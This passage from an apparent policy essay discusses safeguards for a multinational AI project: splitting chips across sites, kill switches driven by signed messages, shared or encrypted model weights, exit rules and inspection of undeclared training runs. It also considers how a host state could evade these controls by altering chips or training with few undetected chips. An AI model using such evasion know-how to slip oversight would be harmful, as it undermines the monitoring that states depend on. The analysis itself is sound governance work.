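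The efficiency loss may be larger than this. In an experiment that Belfield cites, a fairly small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Belfield would keep all the computers in the United States, partly because he thinks spreading them would weaken security and make monitoring harder. Researchers are also hard to spread, because Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities with enough talented people in each.

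Splitting the chips may also delay a breakout without preventing it. Forethought would put half of them in the United States. If the Americans seized that half, a training run that had taken three months might take six. The kill switches are meant to prevent this, but Forethought suspects that the United States would refuse them. Its fallback is to let each founder own some of the chips and destroy its share if the others break the agreement, but that would still leave the American chips running.

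Bostrom describes a switch that would be harder to evade. The data centres would run only while they kept receiving signed messages from enough member countries, so cutting the connection would shut them down. But the host would still have the chips and could try to alter them. Whether the switch worked would depend on how long that took and how soon the other members noticed.

**Limits on copying.** Belfield describes two ways to give members access to the model. They could send requests to a central system without receiving the weights, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies under supervision, much as nuclear power stations hold enriched uranium. Central access leaves less to steal, but it makes every other member dependent on the host. The bridge powers want a partnership precisely because they fear a foreign supplier could cut them off.

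Forethought's encrypted weights would stop a member from using its part alone. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the weights would be most exposed in the data centres that run the model. The host of a data centre would also be much more capable of stealing them than a criminal gang. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company yet had security likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a leading state. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop researchers from taking home what they had learned about training them.

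MIRI's proposed halt on superintelligence includes an exit rule that a joint project could borrow. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still act against it if it later raced for superintelligence. This would distinguish a government that no longer wanted to pay from one that wanted to compete. But a member that expected to build superintelligence within a year would have no reason to give notice.

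Monitoring could give members warning of an undeclared training run. Members could report how their data centres were being used, and inspectors could check the reports. Belfield describes a method that sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run. MIRI would add interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and inspections within 24 hours of a credible concern.

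Monitoring helps most by reducing the chance that a breakout succeeds. With a permanent lead worth 20 a period, A would break out if it thought it had a 20% chance of success, but not if early warning cut that chance to 5%. The main objection is that new ideas are harder for inspectors to detect than chips. A new training method might leave no trace in a data centre until A began using it, and even then it might need so few chips that inspectors missed it. A warning must also come early enough for the others to respond. If they could respond only by attacking, better monitoring might lead them to attack sooner.
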